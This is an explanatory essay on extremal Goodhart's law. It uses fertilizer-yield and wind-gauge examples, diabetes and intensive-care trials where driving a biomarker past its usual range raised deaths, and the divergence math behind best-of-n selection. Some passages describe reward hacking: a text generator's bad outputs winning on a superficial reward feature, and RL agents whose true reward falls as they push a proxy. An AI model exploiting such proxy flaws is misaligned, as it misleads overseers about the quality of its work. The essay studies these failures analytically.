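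Alexander thinks moral theories behave the same way. Under nearly all of them, giving to charity is right and stealing from the poor is wrong, so people have little reason to choose between them in everyday life. But a utilitarian who takes the theory to its limit might want to convert all matter into nervous tissue that feels bliss, while a religious believer might want everyone to spend eternity in worship. Our moral intuitions come from ordinary cases and may be a poor guide to choosing between such futures. Alexander limits this problem to people who, like him, think morality depends on human ideas about it. Someone who believes in independent moral facts can say that one answer is correct, but would still have to find out which.

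He also raised the best objection to his own analogy. The person with the strongest arms usually has a good grip too, even if someone else's is better. But the believer considers a universe of blissful tissue an abomination, nowhere near second best. The objection seems right, and it shows that his two examples are different. A country can lead on one measure of happiness and still do well on the others, which is ordinary tail divergence. The moral theories agree about everyday choices but rank extreme ones in opposite orders, so the relation between them has changed, as in extremal Goodhart.

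## Relationships that bend, reverse or hit a boundary outside the observed range

Manheim and Garrabrant call an extremal failure *model insufficiency* when one law holds everywhere but people have fitted too simple a version of it. They call it *regime change* when a different law holds beyond some point, however well people know the law below that point.

### One law, fitted too simply

Take a farmer whose fields each yield 20 tonnes of grain without fertilizer. Spreading x sacks of fertilizer on a field adds

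G = x − x²/20

tonnes. The farmer doesn't know this formula and has only ever used between 0 and 2 sacks. If her trials are spread evenly over that range, the best straight line through the results is

M = 0.9x + 0.03.

Within the observed range, this line correlates with the true gain at 0.9996 and is never off by more than about 0.03 tonnes. She adopts it as her proxy and starts adding sacks. At 10 sacks the line predicts a gain of 9 tonnes, but the true gain peaks there at 5. At 20 sacks it predicts 18, but the true gain is 0. At 30 sacks it predicts 27, but the true gain is −15, so the field yields a quarter of what it would have with no fertilizer.

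The effect of fertilizer followed the same formula at every amount, but the straight line left out the formula's x² term. That term is only a tenth the size of the x term at 2 sacks but equal to it at 20. Manheim and Garrabrant say this happens when people have too few observations to uncover the true relation, or when people prefer a simpler measure. They call this underfitting in machine learning, as when someone leaves out a polynomial's higher-power terms because those terms are small in the observed region.

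Statisticians have a standard formula for how far off a straight-line prediction may be. Penn State's *Prediction Interval for a New Response* gives it as

ŷ ± t × √( MSE × (1 + 1/n + (x_h − x̄)² / Σ(x_i − x̄)²) ).

Here ŷ is the line's prediction at the new value x_h, n is the number of observations, and x̄ is the mean of the observed values x_i. MSE, the mean squared error, measures how widely the observations scatter around the line. The multiplier t is close to 2 for a 95% interval unless the sample is small. Inside the brackets, the 1 allows for the scatter of individual cases, 1/n for uncertainty about the height of the line, and the last term for uncertainty about its slope. An error in the slope affects the prediction more the farther x_h is from x̄, so the last term grows with the square of that distance.

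Suppose the farmer has measured 100 fields, and differences in soil and weather scatter the results with a standard deviation of 0.1 tonnes. The interval is then about ±0.2 tonnes at 1 sack and ±0.7 at 20 sacks. Even with the wider interval, she would expect 20 sacks to add 18 tonnes, give or take 0.7, when they add nothing. Measuring a million fields in the same range would only narrow the interval to ±0.2 tonnes around the same wrong number. The formula accounts for uncertainty about which straight line is right, but only if the relationship is a straight line. Penn State therefore lists linearity among the conditions for using the formula and allows it only for values within the scope of the model.

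Dropping that assumption makes the prediction much less certain. If the farmer fits a parabola to the same 100 fields, she has the right kind of curve, but her 95% interval at 20 sacks is about ±24 tonnes, because a tiny error in the x² coefficient has an enormous effect that far out. The interval reflects her uncertainty correctly, but it is too wide to show whether 20 sacks would double her crop or destroy it. In *Goodhart Taxonomy*, Garrabrant counts many cases of overfitting, in which a flexible model fits the noise in its data, as extremal Goodhart. A model can therefore fail in this way because it is too simple or because it is too flexible. Likewise, a neural network's close fit to its data doesn't determine what it will predict elsewhere.

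She also has no particular reason to choose a parabola. The curve

G = 10(1 − e^(−x/10))

stays within 0.013 tonnes of the parabola between 0 and 2 sacks, but it levels off at 10 tonnes and never falls. At 20 sacks it gives 8.6. With this much scatter, she would need about 350 fields for an 80% chance of noticing that the relation bends at all. To tell the two curves apart she would need roughly 3,000, even if she knew both formulas, and over a million if she also had to estimate the parabola's coefficients. Whether the gain levels off or reverses is the most important thing for her to know, and trials inside her usual range barely bear on it.

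### A different law past some point

For regime change, Manheim and Garrabrant give a simple model in which the goal is M plus one term up to a threshold a, and M plus another term above it:

G = M + b if M ≤ a, and G = M + c if M > a.

(The paper uses other letters for b and c.) Let a be 10, b be 0 and c be −8. Raising the proxy from 10 to 11 then cuts the goal from 10 to 3. The goal starts rising again right after the drop and is back at 10 when the proxy reaches 18, so in this model someone who keeps optimizing eventually raises the goal above its level before the drop. For the damage to last, the slope has to change as well.

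The farmer's law curves even within her usual range, so with enough precise measurements and some idea of what kind of curve to look for, she could in principle work it out without leaving that range. But nobody could work out c from measurements below the threshold, because its value has no effect there.

A wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was designed for. Damage still depends on the actual wind speed as before, but its relation to the measured speed changes near the top of the scale, where the same reading can mean a strong gale or something much worse. According to O'Reilly's *Model Selection*, almost every measuring device is reliable only in the middle of its scale, so this kind of regime change should be common.

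In their other example, the instruments still work, but the atmosphere changes with height. The atmospheric boundary layer is the lowest part of the atmosphere, where friction with the ground affects the wind. Above it, the relation between wind speed and height is different. An engineer who learned the relation from towers and then looked for wind at ever greater heights would eventually leave the layer where it holds.

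Garrabrant expects relationships to break at the extremes because "patterns tend to break at simple joints", and "the proxy is very large" is a simple way of dividing up the possibilities. O'Reilly's example of Boyle's law offers some support from physics. Under this law, the volume of a gas halves when the pressure doubles, but the law fails at high pressure. Garrabrant's argument is a reason to be suspicious of extreme values, but it doesn't show where a given relationship will break.

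The new regime can also be a rare kind of case whose proxy value is hardly unusual. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a text generator with three possible outputs:

| Output | How often it occurs | Acceptability (the goal) | Reward (the proxy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Bad | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

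The bad output gets its reward through a superficial feature. Because it is rare, the correlation between reward and acceptability is still 0.88. Suppose someone draws several outputs and keeps the one with the highest reward. Average acceptability rises from 0.74 with one draw to 0.84 with four, since the good output usually beats the mediocre one. It then falls because more draws are more likely to include a bad output, which always has the highest reward. With 19 or more draws, average acceptability is lower than if the output were picked at random. The bad output's reward is only 0.02 above that of a good output, so a limit on extreme proxy values would hardly have helped.

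### When the possible cases run out

A correlated normal distribution shows no extremal failure by itself. Garrabrant produced such a failure by cutting the distribution off at a circle, so that only combinations of proxy and goal inside it are possible. If the correlation is 0.8 and the circle has a radius of 5 standard deviations around the mean, the cut removes about 2 cases in 10,000 and leaves the correlation at 0.80.

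As the proxy value approaches the edge of the circle, the highest possible goal value falls. A case with a proxy value of 4 can have a goal value of at most 3, and a case at 4.9 can have a goal value of at most 1. The only possible case at 5 has a goal value of 0, the population average.

| Proxy value | Expected goal, no boundary | Expected goal inside the circle | Cases at least this high on the proxy |
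|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1 in 44 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1 in 800 |
| 3.65 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 1 in 14,000 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 1 in 180,000 |
| 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.0 | 1 in 130 million |
| 4.9 | 3.9 | 0.9 | 1 in 40 trillion |

The boundary does not make selection less effective until the proxy reaches about 3. The expected goal peaks at 2.7 and then falls back to 0. An ordinary sample would contain no sign of this, because only five or six cases in a million have a proxy value above 4.

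A fixed budget can limit how far a proxy and its goal rise together. Exam drill and real teaching may be correlated across schools because good schools are better at both. But a school week has limited hours, so a school that did as much drill as possible would have no time left to teach anything else.

The last column of the table is reassuring only if people draw cases at random. A head teacher who wants the most drill possible can get it by changing the timetable, rather than by searching 40 trillion schools for it.

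In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) showed how boundaries affect agents that learn by trial and error to earn a reward. They describe an agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, by how often the agent takes each action in each state, counting later actions for less. Described this way, the achievable policies form a solid with flat faces. Any reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies, so the true reward and the proxy each increase in a fixed direction throughout the solid, without bending.

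Their argument applies to a walker in a fenced field. She wants to get as far north-north-east as she can, but her rule is to go as far east as possible. Walking due east takes her some of the way towards her goal. Then she meets a fence running from north-west to south-east. She can still get further east by following it south-east, so she does, but every step now takes her further from her goal.

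An agent's training path can likewise turn each time it reaches a new face of the solid. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is below 90 degrees and training starts in the interior, the true reward always rises until the path reaches the first boundary. After that, any turn can make it fall. The risk is lower when the angle is small. It grows as optimization continues because the proxy rises less steeply after each turn.

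Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small artificial environments, such as grids and random networks of states. They made each proxy by blending the true reward with a second random reward. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. That percentage depends on how they generated the rewards, so it isn't an estimate for proxies in general. The experiments do show that a boundary can cause a reversal even when neither reward bends, though most of their imperfect proxies did not cause one.

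### What can tell these cases apart

A close fit inside the observed range doesn't even show whether a prediction outside it will be too high or too low. A statistics textbook from Macmillan fits a line to the number of Target stores in the United States at the end of each year from 1990 to 1993. The correlation is 0.9996, the same as the farmer's. Her line was far too optimistic, but this one predicts 1,220 stores for 2008, well below the actual 1,682.

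More generally, as *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* (2024) points out, the distribution of the data does not specify the relation outside the values it covers, so any prediction there rests on an added assumption. The paper proposes stating an assumption and estimating the upper and lower bounds that follow from it. Inside the range, both bounds coincide with the relation. For example, if the farmer assumed that one more sack never raises or lowers her yield by more than a tonne, she could conclude that 20 sacks will change her yield by between −16.2 and +19.8 tonnes.

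Theory can help predict what happens outside the observed range. An agronomist who knows that too much fertilizer damages roots will expect yields to fall at high enough doses, even without having seen it happen. Known constraints also help, though they may show only that a fitted relationship must fail. MacEwan University's *Prediction and Extrapolation* fits a line to used-car prices that values a 20-year-old car at −$4,746. Since prices can't be negative, the line must fail by the time it reaches zero at about 15 years, but this doesn't tell us what the 20-year-old car is worth.

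Another approach is to assign probabilities to several possible laws and choose the action with the best expected result. Demski and Garrabrant accept in *Embedded Agency* that this Bayesian approach deals with extremal failure in principle, if the beliefs reflect the possible risks well enough. But they doubt that we can trust those beliefs to foresee problems with proposals optimized to look good by the same beliefs. The approach can also fail when the true law is among those considered. If the farmer gave equal weight to the straight line, the levelling curve and the parabola, she would choose about 20 sacks, because the line's huge prediction outweighs the parabola's low one.

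The most direct check is to measure beyond the observed range. In Penn State's *Extrapolation*, researchers counted bacterial colonies at urine concentrations from 0 to 5.80 ml per plate and fitted a rising line. The line predicted 34.8 colonies at 11.60 ml, but when they tested that concentration they found about 15.1, slightly fewer than the line predicts for no urine.

One field with 10 sacks would help the farmer tell the three curves apart better than thousands of fields with 2 or fewer. At 10 sacks, the straight line predicts a gain of 9 tonnes, the levelling curve 6.3 and the parabola 5, and any two of these predictions differ by more than ten times the scatter. She would learn less about 20 sacks from that field, and a trial at 20 or 30 could destroy most of a field's crop. In medicine, some treatments have improved a biomarker while harming patients, and the people harmed in a trial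 of such a treatment are the patients taking part.

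## Medical biomarkers driven past their usual range

A trial that counts heart attacks or deaths needs thousands of patients and several years, because few patients have either in any given month. Researchers therefore often measure a *surrogate endpoint*, a biomarker that changes sooner and is used in place of survival or an outcome that patients feel. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* gives the examples of tumour progression in place of death from cancer and the number of CD4 immune cells in the blood in place of death from AIDS. The biomarker is a proxy for the outcome, which is the goal. A doctor who keeps raising the dose until the biomarker reaches a target is optimizing the proxy.

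### What a validated surrogate can predict

Improving a biomarker may not help the patient. *Evaluation of six months sputum culture conversion as a surrogate endpoint*, which concerns a tuberculosis trial, points out that even a strong association between a surrogate and the outcome doesn't make the surrogate valid. Researchers want to predict a treatment's effect on the outcome from its effect on the surrogate, and a correlation across patients isn't enough for that.

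Prentice proposed the first formal test in 1989. As the review *Informed decision‐making* explains, it requires the surrogate to capture the whole effect of treatment on the outcome. In simplified notation,

λ(t | S, Z) = λ(t | S),

where λ is the death rate at time t among patients still alive, S is the surrogate and Z is the treatment. Once doctors know a patient's biomarker, learning which treatment the patient received should tell them nothing more about the risk of death. The surrogate must also predict death in the first place. This is a very demanding standard, and Buyse (2011), in *Statistical validation of surrogate outcome measures*, suggested that it may have made people too pessimistic about whether any measure could meet it.

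A later approach compares whole trials. Statisticians plot the treatment's effect on the outcome against its effect on the surrogate, with one point for each past trial, and fit a line through the points. The *trial-level* R² is the share of the variation in outcome effects that the line accounts for. *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* describes two problems with relying on this number. First, perfect prediction requires an R² of 1, which never happens in practice, and nobody knows how far below 1 is good enough. Second, unless R² is 1, some uncertainty about the effect on the outcome remains however precisely a new trial measures the effect on the surrogate, whereas a trial that counts deaths directly can reduce its error as far as needed by enrolling more patients.

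Burzykowski and Buyse responded with the *surrogate threshold effect*, the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a real benefit. Suppose 11 past trials tested drugs that lowered a marker by 0, 2, 4, and so on up to 20 points. Deaths fell by an average of 1% per point, and individual trials varied around that average with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. The trial-level R² is then about 0.75. Using the prediction formula from the fertilizer example, a new drug that lowers the marker by 15 points should reduce deaths by 15%, plus or minus about 10 percentage points. For a drug that lowers it by 5 points, the prediction interval includes an increase in deaths. The surrogate threshold effect is about 9.5 points, the smallest reduction in the marker for which the interval excludes zero.

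Suppose a stronger drug lowers the marker by 40 points. The formula predicts 40% fewer deaths, with an interval from 24% to 56%, so this drug clears the threshold by a much wider margin than the 15-point drug. But no past trial went beyond 20 points, and this interval, like the farmer's, assumes a straight line. The surrogate threshold effect sets a minimum change in the marker but no maximum, so careless use of it makes a treatment look safest where researchers have the least evidence about it.

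The type of drug matters as well as the size of the effect. A treatment's effect on deaths is

effect through the marker + effect of everything else the treatment does.

If all 11 trials tested drugs of one class, the fitted line already reflects that class's side effects. A drug of another class could lower the marker by 15 points, well within the range studied, and still kill people by damaging the liver. The models in *Bivariate network meta‐analysis for surrogate endpoint evaluation* therefore allow the relation between surrogate and outcome to differ for each pair of treatments compared.

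Researchers sometimes have to borrow a threshold from another disease. The reporting guideline *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* quotes a trial in patients with one form of heart failure, which used the distance a patient can walk in six minutes. Its investigators chose a threshold of 40 metres, based partly on trials in pulmonary arterial hypertension because heart failure had no such data, and acknowledged that the two diseases differ. The companion guideline for trial protocols, *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, notes that some surrogates have no available threshold.

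### Pushing blood sugar down in long-standing diabetes

Doctors monitor diabetes by measuring glycated haemoglobin, or HbA1c, the percentage of haemoglobin that has sugar attached. It reflects average blood sugar over the previous two or three months. Landman, van Hateren and colleagues (2010) cite an estimate that each one-percentage-point fall in HbA1c was associated with 14% fewer heart attacks, 12% fewer strokes and 14% fewer deaths from any cause. If that relation continued down to normal levels, lowering patients' HbA1c to normal would save many lives.

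The ACCORD trial (Action to Control Cardiovascular Risk in Diabetes) tested intensive glucose lowering in 10,251 patients with type 2 diabetes and a high risk of heart disease (Gerstein, Miller and colleagues, 2008, *Effects of intensive glucose lowering in type 2 diabetes*). The patients' median HbA1c was 8.1%. The investigators randomly assigned half of them to intensive treatment, with an HbA1c target below 6.0%, and half to standard treatment, with a target of 7.0 to 7.9%. A value below 6.0% is normal for a healthy person but was unusual for these patients, who needed an HbA1c of at least 7.5% to enter the trial.

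Within a year, median glycated hemoglobin had fallen to 6.4% in the intensive group and 7.5% in the standard group. The investigators stopped the intensive treatment after an average of 3.5 years because 257 patients in that group had died, compared with 203 in the standard group. The hazard ratio, which compares the death rates in the two groups, was 1.22 (95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.46).

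The earlier estimate of 14% per point predicts that a difference of 1.1 points would reduce deaths by about 15%. That is a hazard ratio of 0.85, well below the trial's confidence interval for deaths. The same estimate was much closer for the trial's main outcome, which combined nonfatal heart attacks, nonfatal strokes and deaths from cardiovascular causes. It implies a hazard ratio of about 0.85 to 0.87, and the trial found 0.90 (0.78 to 1.04). *Glucocentric Drugs in Cardiovascular Disease Protection and Heart Failure* notes that intensive treatment significantly reduced nonfatal heart attacks.

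HbA1c was therefore still a fair proxy for some of what patients care about. According to *Association between On-Treatment Haemoglobin A1c and All-Cause Mortality*, intensive treatment in ACCORD and two similar trials also reduced small blood vessel damage, which can harm the eyes and kidneys. The treatment would have looked successful in a trial that counted only this damage and nonfatal heart attacks.

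The size of the harm is uncertain. The confidence interval nearly reaches 1, and trials that stop early because of a difference tend to exaggerate it. *Hypoglycaemia, Abnormal Lipids, and Cardiovascular Disease among Chinese with Type 2 Diabetes* reports that another large trial, ADVANCE, aimed for an HbA1c below 6.5% and found similar mortality in both groups. The Veterans Affairs Diabetes Trial found no significant difference in mortality. Given these results, a 22% increase in deaths seems to be in the upper part of the plausible range for intensive treatment in general. Neither trial showed the large reduction in deaths that the earlier relation suggested.

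Patients at an earlier stage of diabetes may respond differently. In the United Kingdom Prospective Diabetes Study, newly diagnosed patients who were assigned to intensive treatment had fewer complications of the large blood vessels in the years after the trial ended. *Association between On-Treatment Haemoglobin A1c and All-Cause Mortality* says researchers have attributed the conflicting results to such differences between patients. If that is right, the same reduction in HbA1c helps some patients more than others, so the relation between proxy and goal depends on the patient as well as on the value of the proxy.

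### Normal blood sugar in intensive care

Critically ill people often develop high blood sugar even if they have never had diabetes, and those with the highest levels die more often. Greet Van den Berghe's group tested insulin treatment in a surgical intensive care unit and published the results in *Intensive insulin therapy in critically ill patients* (2001). Among 1,548 patients, mortality in intensive care was 8.0% with conventional treatment and 4.6% with insulin doses that kept blood sugar near normal. Many professional organizations later recommended tight blood sugar control.

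A much larger trial, NICE-SUGAR, found the opposite (Finfer, Chittock and colleagues, 2009, *Intensive versus Conventional Glucose Control in Critically Ill Patients*). It randomly assigned 6,104 patients at 42 hospitals to either a normal blood glucose target (intensive control) or a higher one (conventional control). By day 90, 829 patients in the intensive group and 751 in the conventional group had died, which is one extra death for every 38 patients treated intensively. The odds ratio for death was 1.14 (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.28), and a separate analysis of survival time gave a hazard ratio of 1.11 (1.01 to 1.23).

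| | Van den Berghe's first trial | NICE-SUGAR |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive target | 80 to 110 mg/dl | 81 to 108 mg/dl |
| Conventional treatment | Insulin above 215 mg/dl, then 180 to 200 | Insulin above 180 mg/dl |
| Mortality, intensive | 4.6% in intensive care | 27.5% by day 90 |
| Mortality, conventional | 8.0% in intensive care | 24.9% by day 90 |

The two trials had almost identical intensive targets but different conventional groups. Van den Berghe's group aimed to keep conventional patients at 180 to 200 mg/dl, whereas the conventional patients in NICE-SUGAR averaged 144. Both results could be right if the safest level is somewhere around 140, because near-normal blood sugar would then be better than 190 and worse than 144. The first trial compared two levels, so the benefit of moving from the higher to the lower didn't show that the lower one was best.

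Other explanations are possible. If the first trial's two groups were equal in size, they differed by only about 26 deaths in intensive care, and a single trial with so small a difference can easily overestimate a benefit. Finfer and colleagues point to feeding, because their patients received most of their calories through the gut, while many patients in earlier trials received theirs mainly through a vein. A second trial by Van den Berghe's group, of 1,200 medical patients, found less kidney injury but no difference in mortality, according to the American Thoracic Society's *Intensive insulin therapy*.

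The second trial showed lower mortality with intensive treatment among patients who stayed about three days or more, and higher mortality among those who left or died sooner. The benefit in the first trial was also concentrated in long stays. Among patients who stayed more than five days, 10.6% died with intensive treatment and 20.2% with conventional treatment. But treatment can affect how long a patient stays. If insulin kills a frail patient on the second day, that patient never joins the long-stay group, which then looks healthier. The same kind of selection effect makes champions a misleading sample.

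NICE-SUGAR avoided this problem by selecting patients before assigning treatment, enrolling only those whom doctors expected to need intensive care for at least three days. These should have been roughly the patients who would gain the most from intensive treatment, but more of them died with it than without it. Of the three trials, NICE-SUGAR provides the best evidence on whether to aim for normal blood sugar, at least for patients fed the way its patients were.

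### A harmful level or a harmful way of reaching it

Doctors can change a patient's blood sugar only indirectly, by assigning drugs, doses and targets, and any of these might harm the patient in ways unrelated to the level reached. Finfer and colleagues make this point about their own trial, NICE-SUGAR, calling an attempt to correct a risk factor "a test of a complex strategy". The intensive group received an average of 50 units of insulin a day, three times as much as the conventional group. Doctors recorded severe hypoglycaemia, or dangerously low blood sugar, in 206 patients in the intensive group and 15 in the conventional group.

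If normal blood sugar is itself harmful to these patients, any drug that produces it will harm them. If insulin or hypoglycaemia causes the harm, a gentler drug might reach the same level safely. Only the first explanation would mean that the relation between proxy and goal reverses at low values, as it does past the peak of the farmer's yield curve. In the second case, the level itself could be harmless, and the proxy would fail because it leaves out the harm done by the treatment.

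Severe hypoglycaemia may explain some of the extra deaths in NICE-SUGAR's intensive group, but probably not all of them. That group had 78 more deaths than the control group and 191 more patients with a severe episode. To account for the whole difference, about 41% of those additional patients would have had to die because of their episodes. Among the 206 intensive-group patients who had severe episodes, Finfer and colleagues recorded temporary effects in at most 13 and long-term effects in none. These figures exclude milder episodes, which may also have contributed to the deaths.

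The intensive group had 345 deaths from cardiovascular causes and the conventional group had 269, a gap of 76 that is almost as large as the gap in deaths overall. Finfer and colleagues say this might mean that lowering blood sugar with insulin harms the cardiovascular system, but they did not design the trial to test that. When they compared all categories of death together, the causes did not differ significantly between the groups. The American College of Cardiology's *Normoglycemia in Intensive Care Evaluation–Survival Using Glucose Algorithm Regulation* (2013) concludes that it is unknown whether low glucose, insulin or periodic severe hypoglycaemia did the harm, but still discourages intensive control.

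ACCORD has received more scrutiny. Bonds, Miller and colleagues (2010), in *The association between symptomatic, severe hypoglycaemia and mortality in type 2 diabetes*, compared patients who had needed another person's help during an episode of hypoglycaemia with those who hadn't:

| Deaths per year | Standard treatment | Intensive treatment |
|---|---|---|
| No severe episode | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| At least one severe episode | 3.7% | 2.8% |

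Severe hypoglycaemia appears to explain less than half of the extra deaths in the intensive group. Intensive treatment made severe episodes about three times as common, and patients with a history of them died more often in both groups. In the data that Bonds and colleagues analysed, the intensive group had 57 more deaths than the standard group, and 53 of its 254 deaths occurred in patients who had had a severe episode. After adjustment for other differences between patients, an episode was associated with a 41% higher risk of death in that group. If that whole increase is causal, the episodes caused about 15 of the 53 deaths. The top of the confidence interval gives about 26. Even if hypoglycaemia killed nobody in the standard group, that is less than half of the 57 extra deaths.

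Bonds and colleagues similarly concluded that severe hypoglycaemia did not appear to account for the difference in mortality. Reviewers examined each death and judged only one to be definitely related to hypoglycaemia. These figures could miss some cases, because trial staff asked about episodes at clinic visits, and a patient whose first severe episode was fatal would never have reported it. If a patient died alone at night, the death could also have been hard to classify.

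Intensive treatment probably doesn't protect people who have severe episodes, although the lower row of the table might suggest it does. An aggressive target can cause hypoglycaemia in a fairly robust patient, while a patient who has an episode despite a relaxed target is more likely to be frail. The two groups in that row therefore contain different kinds of people, and the comparison between them is no longer randomized.

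Insulin was also suspected because 77% of patients in the intensive group took it, compared with 55% in the standard group, according to *Glucocentric Drugs in Cardiovascular Disease Protection and Heart Failure*. *Insulin dose and cardiovascular mortality in the ACCORD Trial* (2015) found that each additional unit of insulin per kilogram of body weight per day was associated with an 83% higher risk of cardiovascular death. The association was no longer significant after the analysis adjusted for how ill the patients were at the start. Doctors prescribe more insulin to patients with worse diabetes, which could produce the original association even if insulin is harmless.

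The ORIGIN trial tested insulin more directly by randomly assigning 12,537 people with raised blood sugar and high cardiovascular risk to long-acting insulin or standard care. The main outcomes did not differ significantly between the groups. This is decent evidence that insulin is not generally dangerous to such patients, but it does not show that the more aggressive regimens in ACCORD were safe. Earlier analyses had also failed to implicate rapid glucose reduction or specific drugs.

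The extra deaths are also hard to attribute to low HbA1c. *Epidemiologic Relationships Between A1C and All-Cause Mortality* (Riddle, Ambrosius and colleagues, 2010) examined the average HbA1c that ACCORD patients reached. In the intensive group, the risk of death rose roughly in a straight line as average HbA1c went from 6% to 9%. Intensive treatment appeared riskier than standard treatment only among the patients furthest from the target, whose average stayed above 7%. If low HbA1c had caused the deaths, the extra risk should have been greatest among those who got closest to the target.

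Riddle and colleagues suspect that factors associated with a persistently high HbA1c contributed to the deaths. Some patients may have taken more and more drugs because their HbA1c did not fall, and suffered the side effects without the benefit. Or their diabetes may have been more advanced. *Clinical and pathophysiological links between hypoglycemia and cardiovascular risk* reports that an HbA1c above 8.5% at the start of ACCORD, nerve damage and a history of taking aspirin all predicted death. The first two are signs of severe or long-standing diabetes.

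In this analysis, HbA1c also fails Prentice's test. Patients with the same average HbA1c above 7% had different risks of death depending on which treatment they received. Predicting survival therefore required knowing both a patient's HbA1c and how hard doctors had tried to lower it.

However, the patients who reached a low HbA1c were not a random sample. Those whose levels fell easily may have had milder diabetes and lived longer anyway, which could hide some harm from the low level itself. To isolate the effect of the level, researchers would need to bring similar patients to the same level with different drugs, and to different levels with the same drug. ACCORD let doctors choose the drugs and adjust them to each patient's response, so no re-analysis can fully recover that comparison.

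*Protective effect of intensive glucose lowering therapy on all-cause mortality*, a later re-analysis, adjusts for patients who switched treatment and reverses the trial's result, finding that intensive treatment protects against death from any cause. It uses G-estimation to estimate what would have happened if everyone had kept to their assigned treatment. The estimate depends on having recorded all the important reasons why patients switched, but a doctor who relaxes treatment because a patient seems frail may not write that down. The original comparison doesn't depend on such records, so it is the better guide to what happens when doctors pursue an HbA1c below 6.0% in patients like these.

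For that decision, the cause of the harm makes little difference. A patient needs some treatment to reach the low level, and the treatments available in ACCORD did more harm than good on the measure that matters most. The cause does matter to whether ACCORD is an example of extremal Goodhart. The observed relation between HbA1c and death failed to predict what happened when doctors pushed HbA1c down, but the best available analysis does not show that the failure occurred at extremely low values.

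### J-shaped curves

Observational studies often find that low values of a biomarker are dangerous. In a *U-shaped* curve, the risk of death is high at both ends of the biomarker's range and lowest in the middle. A *J-shaped* curve has a smaller rise at the low end. Either curve looks like direct evidence that the relation between the biomarker and risk reverses.

*J-curve relationship between long term glycemic control and mortality in diabetic patients* followed people with diabetes who had had a heart attack and a procedure to reopen their arteries. The risk of death was lowest for those with an average HbA1c between 6.5% and 7.0%, twice as high at or below 6.5%, and more than three times as high above 8.0%. The doubling is a rough estimate because the two groups it compares had only 29 and 18 deaths.

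A low value can also be the result of illness. People who are dying of cancer or liver disease often eat little and lose weight, which may lower their blood sugar. Their deaths raise the left end of the curve even if low blood sugar is harmless. A study of heart attack patients, cited by Bonds and colleagues, found a U-shaped relation between blood sugar and death in people with and without recognized diabetes. Those without recognized diabetes would seldom have been taking drugs to lower their blood sugar, so treatment can't be the main reason for the deaths among them at the low end, and either the low blood sugar or its cause must have been harmful.

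Researchers can adjust only for the other illnesses they have measured. Randomization solves this problem because it puts about as many people with unmeasured illnesses in one group as in the other. The excess deaths in ACCORD and NICE-SUGAR are therefore stronger evidence against aggressive targets than any J-shaped curve, although neither trial shows which part of the treatment was responsible.

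An observational curve can also make low values look safer than they are. A person with an HbA1c of 6% may have mild diabetes that needs a single pill, or severe diabetes and an HbA1c that doctors have forced down with insulin and several other drugs. If few doctors treat aggressively, most people at 6% have mild diabetes, and their good survival makes 6% look like a sensible target. Once doctors adopt that target, many more people at 6% have severe diabetes and are heavily medicated.

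## How optimizing a proxy changes the cases it is applied to

Optimizing any proxy, such as HbA1c, changes the mix of cases it is applied to. People check the proxy on one mix of cases, the reference distribution, and then use it to select or create a different mix. Its accuracy on the first mix can be weak evidence of its accuracy on the second.

Suppose an essay competition marks its entries with a program. The goal is an essay's true quality and the proxy is the program's mark, both measured in standard deviations from the average essay. The program gives exactly the right mark to 9,999 essays in 10,000. The other one is of average quality, so it deserves a 0, but a quirk in its formatting makes the program give it a 10.

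The usual measure of a proxy's accuracy is its *root-mean-square error*, the square root of its average squared error. For this program it is √(10²/10,000) = 0.1, or a tenth of a standard deviation, which sounds excellent.

The organizers draw n essays at random and give the prize to the one with the highest mark, a procedure called *best-of-n*. A genuine mark of 10 practically never occurs, so an overrated essay wins whenever the draw includes one.

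| Entries | Chance that an overrated essay wins | Average true quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1% | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 2.9 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1.4 |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 0.0 |

The program's average error is 0.001 on a random essay but 6.3 on the winner of a contest with 10,000 entries. The contest works best with about 900 entries. With 100,000, picking a winner at random would work just as well.

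Checking the program beforehand would probably not have helped. Someone who marked 1,000 random essays by hand would have had a 90% chance of finding no errors.

### Density ratio, KL divergence and chi-squared divergence

Let p(x) be the probability of case x under the reference distribution P, and q(x) its probability under Q, the distribution of cases after optimization. (For continuous quantities, these are probability densities.) The *density ratio*

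w(x) = q(x)/p(x)

shows how much more common optimization has made each case. Overrated essays are 0.01% of all essays but 63% of the winners among 10,000, so their density ratio is about 6,300.

There are two common ways to summarize the ratio in a single number. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, is the average logarithm of the ratio among the selected cases:

KL = E_Q[ln w].

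The *chi-squared divergence* is the average squared difference between the ratio and 1 among the reference cases:

χ² = E_P[(w − 1)²].

Both are zero when optimization changes nothing. Since w averages 1 under the reference distribution, the average of w² is 1 + χ².

χ² is more sensitive than KL to very large ratios because it squares them, while KL takes their logarithm. Suppose an optimizer leaves 99% of cases as they were and replaces the other 1% with a single case that used to occur once in a billion. KL is then only 0.15, less than the 0.19 from taking the better of two random essays, but 1 + χ² is about 100,000.

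### How much the average error can grow

The average size of the error after optimization is E_Q|M − G|. We can also calculate it from the reference cases by weighting each one by its density ratio:

E_Q|M − G| = E_P[w × |M − G|].

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-squares. The root-mean-square of w is √(1 + χ²). If ε is the proxy's root-mean-square error before optimization, then

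E_Q|M − G| ≤ ε × √(1 + χ²).

To apply this to best-of-n, let u be the share of reference cases that score below a given case. For a randomly drawn case, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A case wins if the other n − 1 all score lower, which has probability u^(n−1), and any of the n draws could be the winner. The density ratio is therefore

w = n u^(n−1).

Averaging its square over the reference cases gives

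1 + χ² = n²/(2n − 1),

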